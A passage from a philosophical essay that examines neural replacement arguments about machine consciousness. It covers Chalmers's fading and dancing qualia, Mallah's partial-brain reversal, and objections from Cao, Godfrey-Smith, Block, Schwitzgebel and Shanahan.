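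Mallah avoids this by supposing that the signals are right by extreme luck. If 1,000 fibres lead into the remaining brain, and random noise turns each one on or off at each of 100 moments, the chance that every signal is right is less than one in 10^30,000. Nobody will see this happen, but the argument only requires that the case makes sense. Nothing has computed the signals in this case, so no hidden computation could be supporting the missing experience.

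Mallah says that, for an artificial brain, someone could instead predict the signals. This is easier to imagine but more open to objection, because working out the predictions might involve running the missing part of the computation. Even so, it would be strange if calculations that finished last week gave the person a visual experience today. Any experience they produced would more naturally have occurred while they were running.

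In his 2014 paper, Mallah explains how to leave a component out of a computation and treat what would have been its output as an input. This gives a different computation, though it may be closely related to the first. He has in mind components that stay inactive, and thinks leaving these out might not change the experience. But the neurons for the ones column are active during the sum, so a computation that leaves them out also leaves out some of what the intact brain did.

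The remaining neurons lose their influence on the signals they receive, as well as their neighbours. In an intact brain, signals pass back and forth between areas, but in the partial brain the outside signals arrive regardless of what the remaining neurons send out. If some experiences depend on these loops, removing one area could end experiences that also depend on areas still in place, so we can't tell which experiences are left just by listing the remaining areas. The unnoticed loss would then be larger, which doesn't help the replacement arguments.

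### People with one working hemisphere

Real patients provide some evidence that part of a brain can be conscious without the rest. *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (Blackmon, 2016) discusses people who have had a whole hemisphere removed or disconnected, usually to stop severe seizures. Some of them recover well enough to finish college and hold regular jobs. The paper also describes the Wada test, in which doctors inject a barbiturate through the carotid artery to put one hemisphere to sleep for a few minutes, and later do the same to the other. The patient does language and memory tasks with whichever hemisphere is awake. Patients show the normal signs of consciousness during the test, with some impairment, though the drug usually doesn't reach the whole hemisphere.

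So a person can lose a large part of the brain and still have experiences, as Mallah's argument assumes for the early removals. But these patients don't show that the loss would go unnoticed. Nothing replaces the signals that the missing hemisphere would have sent, so the awake hemisphere works differently. Tests can therefore reveal what the patient can no longer do, and some patients describe it themselves.

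Blackmon goes further and argues that the surviving hemisphere already had a mind of its own before the operation. He assumes that a thing's experiences depend only on its intrinsic physical properties, not on its relations to other things. A patient who experiences the loss of a hemisphere must first have experienced interacting with it, and Blackmon attributes that earlier experience to the part of the brain that would survive. The same reasoning applies to the brain minus neuron 1, the brain minus neuron 2, and so on, which implies billions of overlapping minds in one head. Blackmon accepts this result, although Thomas Nagel had treated a similar multiplication of minds as a problem.

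This matters for Mallah because the remaining neurons in his partial brain do what they did in the intact one. If their activity is enough for a partial experience after the surgery, it seems to have been enough before. An ordinary person doing the sum would then have a second subject in her head who knows only about the tens. One could avoid this by saying that the neurons for the tens have their own experience only when the others are gone. But then a group of neurons could gain an experience because its neighbours disappeared, without any change in its own activity. Computationalists in particular can't easily dismiss the extra subjects, since on Mallah's account part of a system can run its own computation inside a larger one.

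### Whether a subject can be partly unified

Another worry is that experience comes as a whole, so it makes no sense for someone to be partly conscious. You may see a page, hear traffic and feel a chair, and these seem to belong to one experience. But an experience can lack something and still be unified. Someone who is blind and deaf can feel the sun on her face and smell the grass as parts of one experience. If Mallah's surgeons start at the back of the brain and work forwards, the person's experience might stay unified for most of the operation while containing less and less.

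It's harder to say what happens if someone removes a strip from the middle and gives each side the signals it would have received from the other, as Zuboff's scientists tried to do. Each side might then support some experiences, but the two sets might not belong together.

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about split-brain patients. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to treat epilepsy. *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective* (Salisbury, 2023) describes a patient known as D.H., who had this surgery at 15. The surgeons left a smaller connection, the anterior commissure, intact. When researchers tested D.H. and four similar patients, visual information passed completely between the hemispheres in four of the five, but information about touch did not. Two of the researchers described D.H. as split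 for touch but not for vision.

Suppose D.H. looks at a poster with his left hand on his lap and a pencil in his right hand. On the partial-unity view, he experiences the poster together with the feeling in his left hand, and also with the feeling in his right hand, but he doesn't experience the two feelings together. This differs from partial consciousness in Mallah's sense, because all three experiences are present and only the connection between the two feelings is missing.

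The philosopher Michael Lockwood supported this view by imagining surgeons who cut the corpus callosum one fibre at a time while the patient is awake. He found it implausible that one fully unified consciousness would suddenly become two separate ones. Yet he later admitted that he couldn't clearly imagine being a partly unified subject and wasn't sure the idea made sense.

Tim Bayne, who thinks a person's experiences at any one time are always unified, grants that this failure of imagination doesn't show that partial unity is impossible. He prefers to explain split-brain patients by supposing that consciousness switches quickly between the hemispheres. Elizabeth Schechter thinks these patients have two separate streams of consciousness, but she agrees that partial unity is coherent, and points out that we couldn't imagine two separate streams in a single act either. Salisbury concludes that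 partial unity is a serious possibility, which seems fair given how much the patients' behaviour leaves open. Mallah's argument doesn't depend on partial unity, because a person can lose some experiences while the rest stay unified.

### Experience that depends on the whole

A stronger version of the unity objection says that parts of an experience exist only because the whole does. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, uses this idea to reject Chalmers's argument without accepting Mallah's partial experiences. He asks what would happen if surgeons replaced all the neurons that handle vision before any others. If Joe then lost only his visual experience, he would be badly mistaken about what he was experiencing, and Chalmers's objection to fading would still apply. So Mogensen denies that Joe would lose only his visual experience.

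His reason is a view he calls neural holism. The neurons that handle hearing produce an experience of sound only as part of a large pattern of brain activity that brings together information from many areas. As surgeons replace neurons with chips, that pattern keeps its shape, but it gradually becomes less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe has the original experience, but he never has a different one, so he is never definitely conscious but wrong about his experience.

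If Mogensen is right, replacing the visual areas wouldn't leave a person with every experience except vision. But removing those areas takes away part of the pattern. Neural holism allows the remaining areas to be conscious if they form a large enough pattern of their own, and cases of people with one hemisphere suggest that half a brain can do this. If the remaining areas in Mallah's case form such a pattern, the person is conscious and wrongly believes that he sees. If they don't, he has lost all experience, even though his remaining neurons work as before. Assumption 2 is false in either case.

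### Less of the same experience

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom also describes a loss of experience that involves no mistake. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines one with unreliable parts. One part, for example, should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, but is right only 99 per cent of the time. By luck, every part gives the right output throughout a run. We can imagine a series of similarly lucky computers with less and less reliable parts. The series starts with a computer that runs the program and ends with one that only seems to, because its parts ignore their inputs and produce outputs at random.

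All the parts become unreliable together, so there is no reason for one piece of the experience to go before another. Bostrom thinks the *quantity* of the whole experience falls instead. A computer whose parts are partly unreliable might have 0.85 of an experience, which would feel exactly like a complete one. If the experience were pain, he says, there would be less of it in the same sense that there is less pain when one person feels it than when two people do. If Joe's experience faded like this, what it was like would stay the same, so there would be no such change for him to notice.

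This seems to describe Bostrom's computers better than neural replacement, where surgeons replace some neurons completely and leave others alone. Bostrom considers splitting one conscious computer into two by separating its components one at a time, and concludes that fragments of the experience would be fully duplicated. By the same reasoning, a brain that lost one area after another would lose pieces of experience. If the surgeons chose neurons at random, so that every area lost a few at each stage, it would be harder to say which description was right.

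Mogensen objects that Bostrom doesn't say what happens at the end of the series. If every reduction preserves what the experience is like, Robot must be conscious, but if the last one doesn't, the experience suddenly disappears. Bostrom could reply that the last step removes only a tiny quantity of experience, so the loss isn't the dramatic one that Chalmers rejected.

### Treating silicon differently

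Computationalists might reject assumption 2 for fixed-sequence components but keep it for silicon chips. They can do this consistently by saying that the chips carry out the original computation and the fixed-sequence components don't. But the replacement argument was supposed to show that carrying out the same computation is enough for consciousness. If computationalists have to assume this to explain why chips aren't inert, the argument gives an opponent no reason to agree.

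Chalmers replied to Bishop that fixed-sequence components might destroy beliefs along with experience, and Mallah answered that surgeons could leave the belief-forming areas alone. A computationalist could instead restrict the claim about accurate judgement to people whose whole functional organisation is intact. The partial brain is then not a counterexample, because part of its organisation is missing, and neither is a brain with fixed-sequence components in its colour areas. Joe still has his full organisation, so he should be right about what he sees.

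The restriction isn't arbitrary, since we already expect people with brain damage to make unusual mistakes. But it's hard to find evidence for the restricted claim that would persuade someone who thinks neurons matter, because the people we know to be good judges of their experience have both an intact organisation and ordinary neurons. The partial brain also suggests a simple explanation of why these people are usually right. The areas that form beliefs about colour respond to certain signals, which in ordinary life come from working colour areas. This explanation leaves open whether the colour areas support experience because of their organisation or because they consist of neurons.

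Silicon still differs from Mallah's main example, in which the person with the partial brain keeps his false belief only through an extraordinary coincidence. A silicon brain would make the same mistake reliably for a lifetime. Someone might find it unlikely that the laws of nature would allow a healthy, rational being to be wrong so consistently, so Chalmers's argument keeps some weight. An opponent can answer that the mistake would be reliable because engineers would have designed the chips to reliably send the same signals as the neurons they replaced.

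## Whether a neuron can be replaced without changing what the brain does

In the thought experiments so far, the new parts send the right signals by stipulation. Some philosophers reject Mallah's assumption 0, that the rest of the brain works as before. They think that what neurons do depends so closely on their chemistry that any silicon replacement would disturb the cells around it.

### What neurons do besides firing

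On the simplest view, a neuron receives spikes through its synapses and either fires or stays silent. A chip with a few wires could manage that. But Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that neuroscientists now have a much richer picture of the brain, in which spikes are only one of many important activities. The table gives some of the others:

| Activity | Why a part that only handled spikes might disturb the brain |
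|---|---|
| Chemical signalling | Some signals, such as nitric oxide, spread through the tissue and reach cells that have no synapse with the neuron |
| Metabolism | Molecules that supply energy also act as signals |
| Glial cells | Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control a startle response |
| Learning and growth | A neuron's responses change with use, so a part that never changed would become less accurate |
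| Electric fields | Currents across the membranes of many cells produce brain waves, which may affect attention |
| Timing | A late signal can miss the others it should have coincided with |

The clearest example is ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. A passage from Cao's paper, quoted in the forum post *Is the mind a program?*, lists its other roles. Astrocytes use ATP to spread waves of calcium, which affect how neurons fire. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spikes and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Inside a neuron, ATP is a source of another messenger that can change the neuron's responses in less than a second. A battery-powered chip would do none of this, so a person with enough neurons replaced by such chips might stop getting sleepy at night.

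Chalmers's chips have transducers that handle chemical signals. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, a later post in the same series, describes what this would require. The chip needs detectors for every kind of neurotransmitter all over its surface, because it matters where a molecule arrives. It also has to make new neurotransmitters, and it must recycle the old ones to avoid running out of ingredients. Some of the reactions that the chip was supposed to simulate would then actually be happening inside it. The post suggests that building a neuron may be the only way to do a neuron's job.

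That goes further than the example supports. A part with a silicon processor and machinery at its surface for making chemicals would still be very different from a neuron, though also from an ordinary chip, and the post grants that a designer could rearrange some of the internal chemistry. Chalmers suggests leaving out the transducers between neighbouring chips, but this doesn't help much with signals that spread through the tissue, because a chip deep inside the patch may still have to release them for neurons further away.

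Some properties of neurons, such as their colour, are irrelevant to assumption 0 because they don't affect other cells. A commenter on the forum post suggested that fluctuations in ATP might be only a source of errors, or that the brain might have enough redundancy to compute the same things without them. The author replied that with so many candidate processes, at least one probably matters. This seems right, but a process that matters could still be easy to imitate. To show that assumption 0 is false, critics need to find a process that affects the rest of the brain and that no artificial part could reproduce.

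### Brain waves in flies

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks that large-scale electrical patterns such as brain waves are important for experience. Much of his evidence comes from flies. In one experiment, Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, which flickered at different rates. A fly's brain activity reflected the flicker of whichever object it attended to. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but the researchers activated a reward circuit to make them associate the smaller one with reward. The flies then paid more attention to the smaller object, and brain waves of 20 to 30 cycles a second synchronized with its flicker.

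If these waves help to direct attention, chips that did not produce them would change what the animal attended to, and assumption 0 would be false. But a designer would then know that the chips also had to produce the waves. If the waves only accompany attention, chips could leave them out and assumption 0 would still hold. Someone who thought the waves were necessary for experience would then face Chalmers's original problem, because a person without them would still attend to things and describe them as usual.

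Godfrey-Smith doesn't rule out an artificial system with the right kind of waves, but he thinks it would need real physical activity like a brain's, not just a program describing that activity. He also reports a good objection from Ned Block. If brain waves matter so much, we might expect the flickering of electric lights and other things constantly around us to have obvious effects on our experience.

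### Almost the same

Godfrey-Smith's main objection to the replacement argument is that a brain could not have a perfect functional duplicate, because functional similarity comes in degrees. If a process takes a millisecond longer in silicon, the two brains are doing slightly different things. The objection doesn't depend on which process differs. Such differences add up as surgeons replace more neurons, so he sees no reason to think that experience stays the same. It could change slightly at first and become very different later.

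Chalmers answered him at the talk by citing a passage from *The Conscious Mind*. Biological neurons are noisy, so their responses to the same input vary. If a neuron usually fires between 9 and 11 milliseconds after a certain input, a chip that fires after 10 milliseconds does something the neuron could easily have done. The chip doesn't have to match what the neuron would have done on that occasion, as long as it stays within the neuron's normal range.

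This is a good answer because it sets a limit on how much difference to allow and bases that limit on the brain itself. Godfrey-Smith replies that the range keeps moving. Neurons change through their own activity, so after a year the neuron might usually fire after 7 or 8 milliseconds, while the chip still takes 10. But a designer could make the chip change too. Cao suggests counting changes in a neuron's state as part of its output, since they affect how it will respond later. A chip that also copied these changes would follow the neuron as its range moved. Such a chip would be harder to build, but not impossible just because neurons change.

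Godfrey-Smith says that if a process behind an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience changes too, but only slightly. To explain Joe's faded pink, small functional differences would have to add up to a large one, such as the loss of brain waves, without making Joe behave abnormally. This could happen over billions of replacements, but Godfrey-Smith hasn't shown that it would. He says similarly of dancing qualia that an outside observer could detect small differences when someone flips the switch, even if the subject noticed nothing. These differences might be real, but a difference of a few milliseconds wouldn't explain an experience changing from red to blue.

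### Bicycle chains and green brains

Cao argues that what a thing does limits what it can be made of. Nobody could make a working bicycle chain out of Swiss cheese. The brain does far more than a bicycle chain, and often uses one process for several jobs, so the limits on its materials should be much stricter.

*Is the mind a program?* argues from evolution that the brain probably has no separate level of "software" that we could copy while ignoring the biology. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines. Brains never had to exchange programs, and keeping the two separate takes energy. Evolution also tends to build new abilities by making scattered changes to whatever is already there.

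In a note, Cao quotes Mazviita Chirimuuta, who draws a different lesson from the same biology. Living things keep working despite constant disturbance and constant change in their parts. Chirimuuta compares the patterns that matter to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air moves through it. We might therefore find these patterns by looking at larger groups of cells and ignoring much of the detail. Cao doubts that such a description would capture a whole mind, though she is more optimistic about computers reproducing a few specific abilities.

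She also says that her argument concerns only whether different materials can have the brain's functional organisation. It leaves open whether everything with that organisation has the same experiences, so her view is compatible with the principle of organisational invariance. She objects to the idea that silicon could provide an example of it.

### Objections that allow the chips

Block objected instead, as Godfrey-Smith reports it, that even if the person's behaviour stayed exactly the same, it would beg the question to conclude that experience couldn't change. In an exchange with the philosopher Michael Tye, quoted in Godfrey-Smith's notes, Block did say that some of a neuron's signals might be impossible to simulate quickly enough in a small space. For example, neurotransmitters seep slowly into the surrounding fluid, and molecules pass directly between neurons through channels called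 gap junctions. But he set these difficulties aside and assumed that the chips would work.

Piper (2011), in *The "Human Mental State Multiple Realizability in Silicon Thesis" is False*, makes a similar charge against the dancing qualia argument. He says it assumes a chip can have the relevant causal powers of a neuron, which someone who identifies experiences with particular physical states would deny. If "relevant" means the powers that affect other cells, this is assumption 0. If it means the powers that produce experience, Chalmers argues for it rather than simply assuming it, using the claim that a rational person would notice a large change in experience. Block's and Piper's charge is therefore strongest as an objection to that claim.

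Block set out his own view in the 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* and later discussed it on the podcast Mindscape. He distinguishes a role, such as adding two numbers, from the realizer that carries it out, such as a set of gears or an electronic circuit. He thinks consciousness may need a certain kind of realizer. One candidate is the way brains repeatedly convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Some comb jellies have an almost entirely electrical nervous system at one stage of life, but Block speculated that purely electrical systems were an evolutionary dead end. He also called his idea about consciousness a speculation, and gave even odds on whether computation or something beneath it matters for consciousness.

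Block says he cares about mechanisms, not the material itself, and he thinks artificial neurons that worked with different ions might do just as well. This brings him closer to Chalmers than it first seems, because a mechanism is itself a pattern of causes and effects. Part of their disagreement may be about how much detail an artificial neuron has to copy. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a post on SelfAwarePatterns, reports that Block expects people to argue that his realizers are computational too. He answers that if we keep going to lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't computational.

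In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If being alive matters because of how living cells affect one another, his view is a reason to doubt assumption 0. If it matters in some other way, surgeons could satisfy assumption 0 with lifeless chips and the person might still lose experience. The chips would then be like Mallah's inert parts, and we would need a reason to think that life makes this difference even when it doesn't affect what the brain does.

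### If only brains could be isomorphs

Chalmers said that if neural function were uncomputable, his principle would still be true but wouldn't apply to silicon. He could say the same about ATP, nitric oxide and brain waves, but the principle would then tell us almost nothing about computers. Cao gives the example of a green brain. A brain's colour isn't part of its functional organisation, so nothing in that organisation rules out a green brain. But probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, in which case the laws of nature don't allow a green functional duplicate. Silicon might be similar, in that being made of it would make no difference to a brain's experience, but no brain could be made of it.

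Chalmers thought it would be arbitrary if organisation determined experience only in systems that surgeons could gradually convert into one another. Cao's view avoids this problem, because she can accept that organisation determines experience in every possible isomorph and add that all of them would be physically much like us.

The answer depends on how much detail we include in the organisation, which philosophers call its grain:

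| What has to match | What could be an isomorph of a brain | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes, within the brain's normal variation | Possibly an ordinary computer | The principle applies to computers, but we may have left out something that affects later spikes |
| Spikes, chemical signals and the effects of learning | Perhaps an artificial cell, or a computer that simulates all of this | The principle may not apply to any computer that we could build |
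| Every event, down to single ions | At most an exact physical copy | The principle says nothing about silicon |

Chalmers chooses a grain fine enough to settle how the person is disposed to behave. He thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient and that a coarser one might be too. But Godfrey-Smith points out that behaviour also comes in degrees, since someone can lift an arm a millimetre higher than last time. If every such difference counts, we need a grain near the bottom of the table, where a person today may not even be an isomorph of the same person yesterday. Chalmers's point about noise is a reason to choose a coarser grain. The organisation then has to include whatever keeps behaviour within its normal range, and neuroscientists would have to find out how much of the brain's chemistry that involves.

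Another of Piper's objections also depends on this choice. Chalmers says that digestion isn't just a matter of organisation, because a stomach gradually replaced with metal would stop digesting even if the pattern of causes stayed the same. Piper answers that the pattern would not stay the same, because the metal wouldn't do what enzymes do. Both can be right if Chalmers has a coarse pattern in mind and Piper a fine one. But if the pattern includes the particular chemistry of enzymes, by the same standard a silicon brain doesn't have the pattern of a biological brain either.

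A computer might meet the middle standard even if no chip could work inside a skull. A chip among living neurons has to release real chemicals at the right moments, but a computer simulating the whole brain only has to calculate their effects, because the other neurons are simulated too. Cao doubts this is practical. Simulating how two proteins interact for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, and she thinks some simulations may be physically impossible in the time and space available. A very slow simulation might still have the right organisation, but surgeons couldn't connect its parts to a living brain running at normal speed. Chalmers suggests slowing the other system to match, which is easier to imagine for a robot than for a person.

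So the replacement argument could fail even if a simulated brain would be conscious. The argument needs a series of working brains that starts with a person's and ends with the computer. If surgeons couldn't make the intermediate brains, Joe couldn't exist, and we would need some other reason to think that the simulation had experiences.

### Lists in a noisy brain

In one way, a fixed-sequence component is easier to build than a functional replacement, because it ignores its inputs and so doesn't need detectors or a way to calculate a response. It still has to release the right chemicals, but it can do this by following a list.

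This replacement requires someone to know the list in advance. For the unit that fires only when both its inputs are on, the list was "fire, silent, silent, fire". The second entry is "silent" because only the first input was predicted to be on at step 2. If noise turned on the second input too, the original unit would fire, but the component would stay silent.

A living brain would produce many such errors. Halfway through the surgery, about 40 billion neurons remain. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of departing from the prediction in any millisecond, about 40 would do so every millisecond, even before their errors affected other neurons. The brain's activity would soon differ from the run for which the lists were made.

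Chalmers's point about noise doesn't justify using a fixed-sequence component, because the component's output might suit the inputs someone expected but be quite wrong for the ones that arrive. A functional replacement, by contrast, can differ from the neuron and still respond to its actual inputs as the neuron might have.

The problem is worst in the middle of the series. A single component among 80 billion neurons would probably do little harm, and once every neuron has been replaced, none remain whose activity could conflict with the lists. But the question of whether experience has faded arises in the middle. Clamps could keep the brain's activity on its predicted course, as Gidon and colleagues suggest, but they would then be controlling the remaining neurons too. Alternatively, one could suppose that the predictions come true by luck. That is enough for a thought experiment, but assumption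 0 would then hold for fixed-sequence components only in an extraordinary case, whereas good functional replacements would satisfy it all the time.

### Running the same brain twice

None of this is a problem for a deterministic digital network. If an engineer saves its state, restores it and supplies the same inputs, the network repeats the run exactly. This works even if the program uses random numbers, because computers usually generate them by a fixed procedure that the engineer can restart from the same point. The engineer can record every unit's output during the first run and use the recordings as lists during the second. Every list will be right, whatever order the engineer replaces the units in.

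This is why it helps Bishop that his subject is a robot, and why Mallah can start from an artificial brain. This restriction barely weakens their arguments against a computationalist, who thinks any machine running the right program is conscious and so has to accept that a deterministic one could be. A computationalist who replied that the program needs genuine randomness would be saying that consciousness needs more than computation in the usual sense. As Block mentioned on Mindscape, a Turing machine can't compute a truly random sequence, such as one produced by decaying atoms, and people usually define computation to exclude such cases.

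The restriction means that the reversed argument starts from a system whose consciousness is in doubt. Everyone agrees that the person at the start of Chalmers's series has experiences, but Godfrey-Smith can say that Bishop's robot never had any. The reversed argument therefore can't show Godfrey-Smith that experience survives when parts follow a list of pre-specified activity. Bishop doesn't need it to, because he is trying to refute people who think the robot is conscious.

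It also affects Mallah's claim that anyone who accepts the original argument must accept an artificial brain as the starting point for the reversed one. If Cao is right about neurons, the original argument never reaches an artificial brain, or at least not one that runs on an ordinary computer. Computationalists would then lose that argument's support, but they would still believe that the right program makes a robot conscious, which is all Bishop's argument needs to begin. The objections from biology therefore weaken the original argument more than the reversed one.

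## Whether a person would notice a change in experience

Suppose that engineers could make parts that always send the right signals, so that neither chemistry nor noise gets in the way. Both replacement arguments still have to get from what a person can notice to what the person experiences. Joe insists that he sees bright red, and the person with the switch says that the apple has looked red all along. The arguments treat such judgements as a sign that experience has not changed. Mallah's list puts this step into one assumption, but it combines three claims:

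1. The person's judgements about experience stay the same during the replacement.
2. Rational, attentive people usually judge their own experience correctly.
3. The person goes on judging correctly while surgeons replace parts of the brain.

If a person's judgements depend only on how their brain functions, replacing neurons with chips that work the same way would leave those judgements unchanged, but components that follow a fixed sequence might change them. Even if rational people usually judge their own experience correctly, their judgements could become unreliable during the surgery.

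Joe's judgements about his experience may have been reliable for years, but they can't show whether replacing his neurons with silicon chips changes that experience. The chips send the same signals as the neurons did, so his judgements would be the same either way. They would still respond to other changes, such as the players changing into green uniforms.

### Trusting Joe but not Robot

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that the fading qualia argument can't persuade the people it is meant for. These people start out unsure whether Robot is conscious. They must therefore doubt Robot's reports of vivid experiences, because if they trusted those reports, they wouldn't need an argument. Yet Chalmers expects them to trust Joe, who says the same things because of the same functional organisation.

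It would be odd to distrust Robot's reports but trust those of a system with just one neuron left. Schwitzgebel grants that any fading would probably be over by then, so he considers two systems nearer the middle, one with slightly more neurons than the other. If Robot isn't conscious, we can reasonably assume that the system with fewer neurons isn't either, while the other may still have some faint experience. Someone who distrusts the first system's reports has no obvious reason to trust the second's. We could extend our trust in ordinary people to systems with fewer and fewer neurons, or our distrust of Robot to systems with more and more, and he sees no reason to prefer either.

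Some philosophers think that introspection, the process by which we know our own experiences, can never be wrong. This doesn't help Chalmers, because a sceptic who accepts this can still say that Robot isn't introspecting when it reports an experience, and that Joe may not be either.

Chalmers could reply that the two are relevantly different because everyone agrees that Joe has some experience, and the generalisation about accurate judgement is about conscious beings. But having one experience doesn't make someone right about the others. If Joe hears the crowd because his auditory neurons are intact, hearing it gives him no way to check whether his silicon visual areas are producing an experience of red.

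Schwitzgebel uses a deliberately crude model to explain why Joe would be wrong. Suppose one part of the brain handles introspection by sending queries to other parts. It queries the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, about whether an experience of red is occurring there, and bases its judgement on the answer. If surgeons have replaced the occipital lobe with silicon, the answer will be the same as before, whether or not the experience remains. He compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green. Someone with excellent eyesight would call the tree green, and the mistake would be easy to understand.

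Real introspection is unlikely to be this simple, as he admits. But any more realistic process would also depend on signals that the chips reproduce. The model therefore gives a sceptic a reason to expect Joe's mistake, whereas Chalmers's argument requires the mistake to be hard to explain.

None of this shows that Robot lacks experience. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) supports a conclusion similar to Chalmers's with an argument that doesn't depend on what anyone would notice. If the universe contains many species that build cities and talk to one another, it would be suspiciously lucky for ours to be among the few made of the right stuff for consciousness. This doesn't show that running a computation is enough for consciousness, because the aliens might share something else with us.

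### A critic of functionalism sees his own scan

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2015) describes a variant in which the person undergoing the replacement is Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory (IIT). The theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch expect an ordinary computer to have very little Φ, even if it is running a perfect simulation of a human brain.

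In one thought experiment, tiny robots enter Tononi's brain without his knowledge. When they switch off a neuron, they send its incoming signals to an outside computer, which calculates the neuron's response and sends it back. The computer also takes over the connections between neurons that it already simulates, because physical feedback matters in IIT, Tononi's theory of consciousness. Φ falls as the process continues, so according to IIT his consciousness should fade. The process ends with a digital twin who behaves as Tononi would and still says that simulated brains feel nothing.

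Shanahan then imagines showing the twin a scan of the twin's own head, in which all the neurons are inactive. The twin can refuse to believe the scan, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Refusing to believe the scan would be unreasonable, since it is accurate. Tononi and Koch say that their own consciousness is the one thing they are absolutely certain of, and the twin's organisation will lead him to say the same. Shanahan concludes that the twin would have to give up his objection.

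The twin's change of mind is weak evidence, though. If the original Tononi believed a forged scan, he would reason the same way and might also give up his theory. We would learn nothing from this about whether simulated brains are conscious. The twin's scan is genuine, but we still have to decide whether to believe him when he says he is conscious, which is the problem Schwitzgebel raised about Robot.

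Next, Shanahan imagines torturing the twin and then restoring Tononi's biological brain. According to IIT, nobody suffered, although Tononi remembers agony. Tononi could say that the memory is false but bad enough in itself. So Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before his biological brain is restored. If IIT is right, Tononi would get the money without anyone suffering, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. Shanahan is probably right, but people could refuse because they aren't completely sure of IIT. Someone who thought there was only a one per cent chance that the twin would feel the torture might still turn down the money.

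Shanahan has a better objection to Tononi's certainty about his own consciousness. A machine could calculate its own Φ and announce the result. If engineers replaced its parts with a digital simulation, it would correctly announce that it was no longer conscious. Tononi's high Φ, however, plays no part in causing him to say that he is conscious, and his twin says it for corresponding reasons. A supporter of IIT therefore has to explain why Tononi knows that he is conscious while the twin is wrong. They could answer that having an experience can justify a belief about it without causing the belief. Shanahan doesn't reject IIT or defend functionalism. He thinks we should wait until we meet such machines and see how we come to treat them.

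Some critics of computationalism are willing to say that the twin is wrong. In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) reject physicalism and hold that experience is a fundamental part of reality. They think a separate conscious subject can exist only where a living body keeps producing its own parts and boundary. An artificial system could meet this condition in principle, but they know of none that does. They compare a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make the computer wet. They also accept that something could function as we do and feel nothing.

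Someone who shares this view has a reason to distrust Robot that doesn't depend on introspection. That reason applies less clearly to Joe, whose remaining neurons are still alive. Bekkers and Ciaunica agree with Chalmers that physics alone can't explain experience, so the dispute about replacement isn't simply between physicalists and everyone else.

### Two meanings of a changing experience

Schwitzgebel also applies his objection to the dancing qualia argument. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise a further problem with that argument in *Let's Dance!*, where they accuse Chalmers of confusing a *change of experience* with an *experience of change*. A change of experience occurs when experience differs from one moment to the next, whereas an experience of change occurs when someone experiences that difference.

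Suppose a patient with toothache gets out of a dentist's chair and a patient without toothache sits down. What the person in the chair feels has changed, but nobody has felt a pain stop. The dancing qualia argument requires an experience of change, because only that would be strange for a rational person to miss. According to van Heuveln and colleagues, Chalmers has established only a change of experience.

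In their version, a man called Bob sees an apple as red when the switch connects his natural visual cortex and as blue when it connects a silicon duplicate. No observer in the rest of Bob's brain watches the colour change, because the rest of the brain doesn't see anything without a visual cortex. They ask whether the newly connected system, made up of Bob's body, one visual cortex and the rest of his brain, experiences any change. They don't think it helps to ask whether Bob is still the same person after the switch, since the answer depends on whether we identify people by their material or by their organisation.

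They have two main reasons to think that it doesn't. One is about memory. Chalmers believes that experiences accompany physical states, so a brain can't store an experience itself and take it out later. It has to reconstruct the experience, probably by using some of the same mechanisms that produced it. If these are in the visual cortex, replacing the cortex also changes how the apple looks in memory:

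| Connected cortex | How the apple looks now | How Bob remembers it looking a second ago | Does he notice a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Red | Red | No |
| Silicon | Blue | Blue | No |

The other reason comes from a more drastic version of the experiment, in which each flip of the switch destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. The new brain would be the same if there had never been an old one, so it can't have access to what the old one experienced. Van Heuveln and colleagues think the same is true of the original case. The system with the silicon cortex is in the same physical state as it would be if the silicon had been connected all day, and in that case it would notice nothing.

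This last step assumes that an experience depends only on the brain's state at one instant. But some experiences seem to take time. To hear a note slide upwards, we have to hear more than one pitch. If an experience depends on half a second of brain activity, Bob's experience just after the flip might include both colours, because the cortex changed during that half-second, though Chalmers would still have to show that it does.

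On their account, Bob's one mistake is thinking that the apple looked the same a second ago, when it really looked different. This is less puzzling than being wrong about a present experience, because we are used to errors of memory, though not to such large ones after a second. Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, so the objection doesn't apply to fading qualia. Mogensen reports that Chalmers once thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger, but by 2010 preferred the fading qualia argument.

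In the unpublished draft *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides suggests instead that the person might notice something, because random events in the brain could soon put the neurons and the backup circuit into different states. Switching between them would be like alternating the frames of two slightly different videos, which can look wrong even if each video looks fine. But switching between two *biological* circuits would produce the same effect. If the person noticed it, he would be noticing a difference in the signals, which is not evidence about whether silicon changes how the apple's colour looks to him.

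### People who are wrong about their own experience

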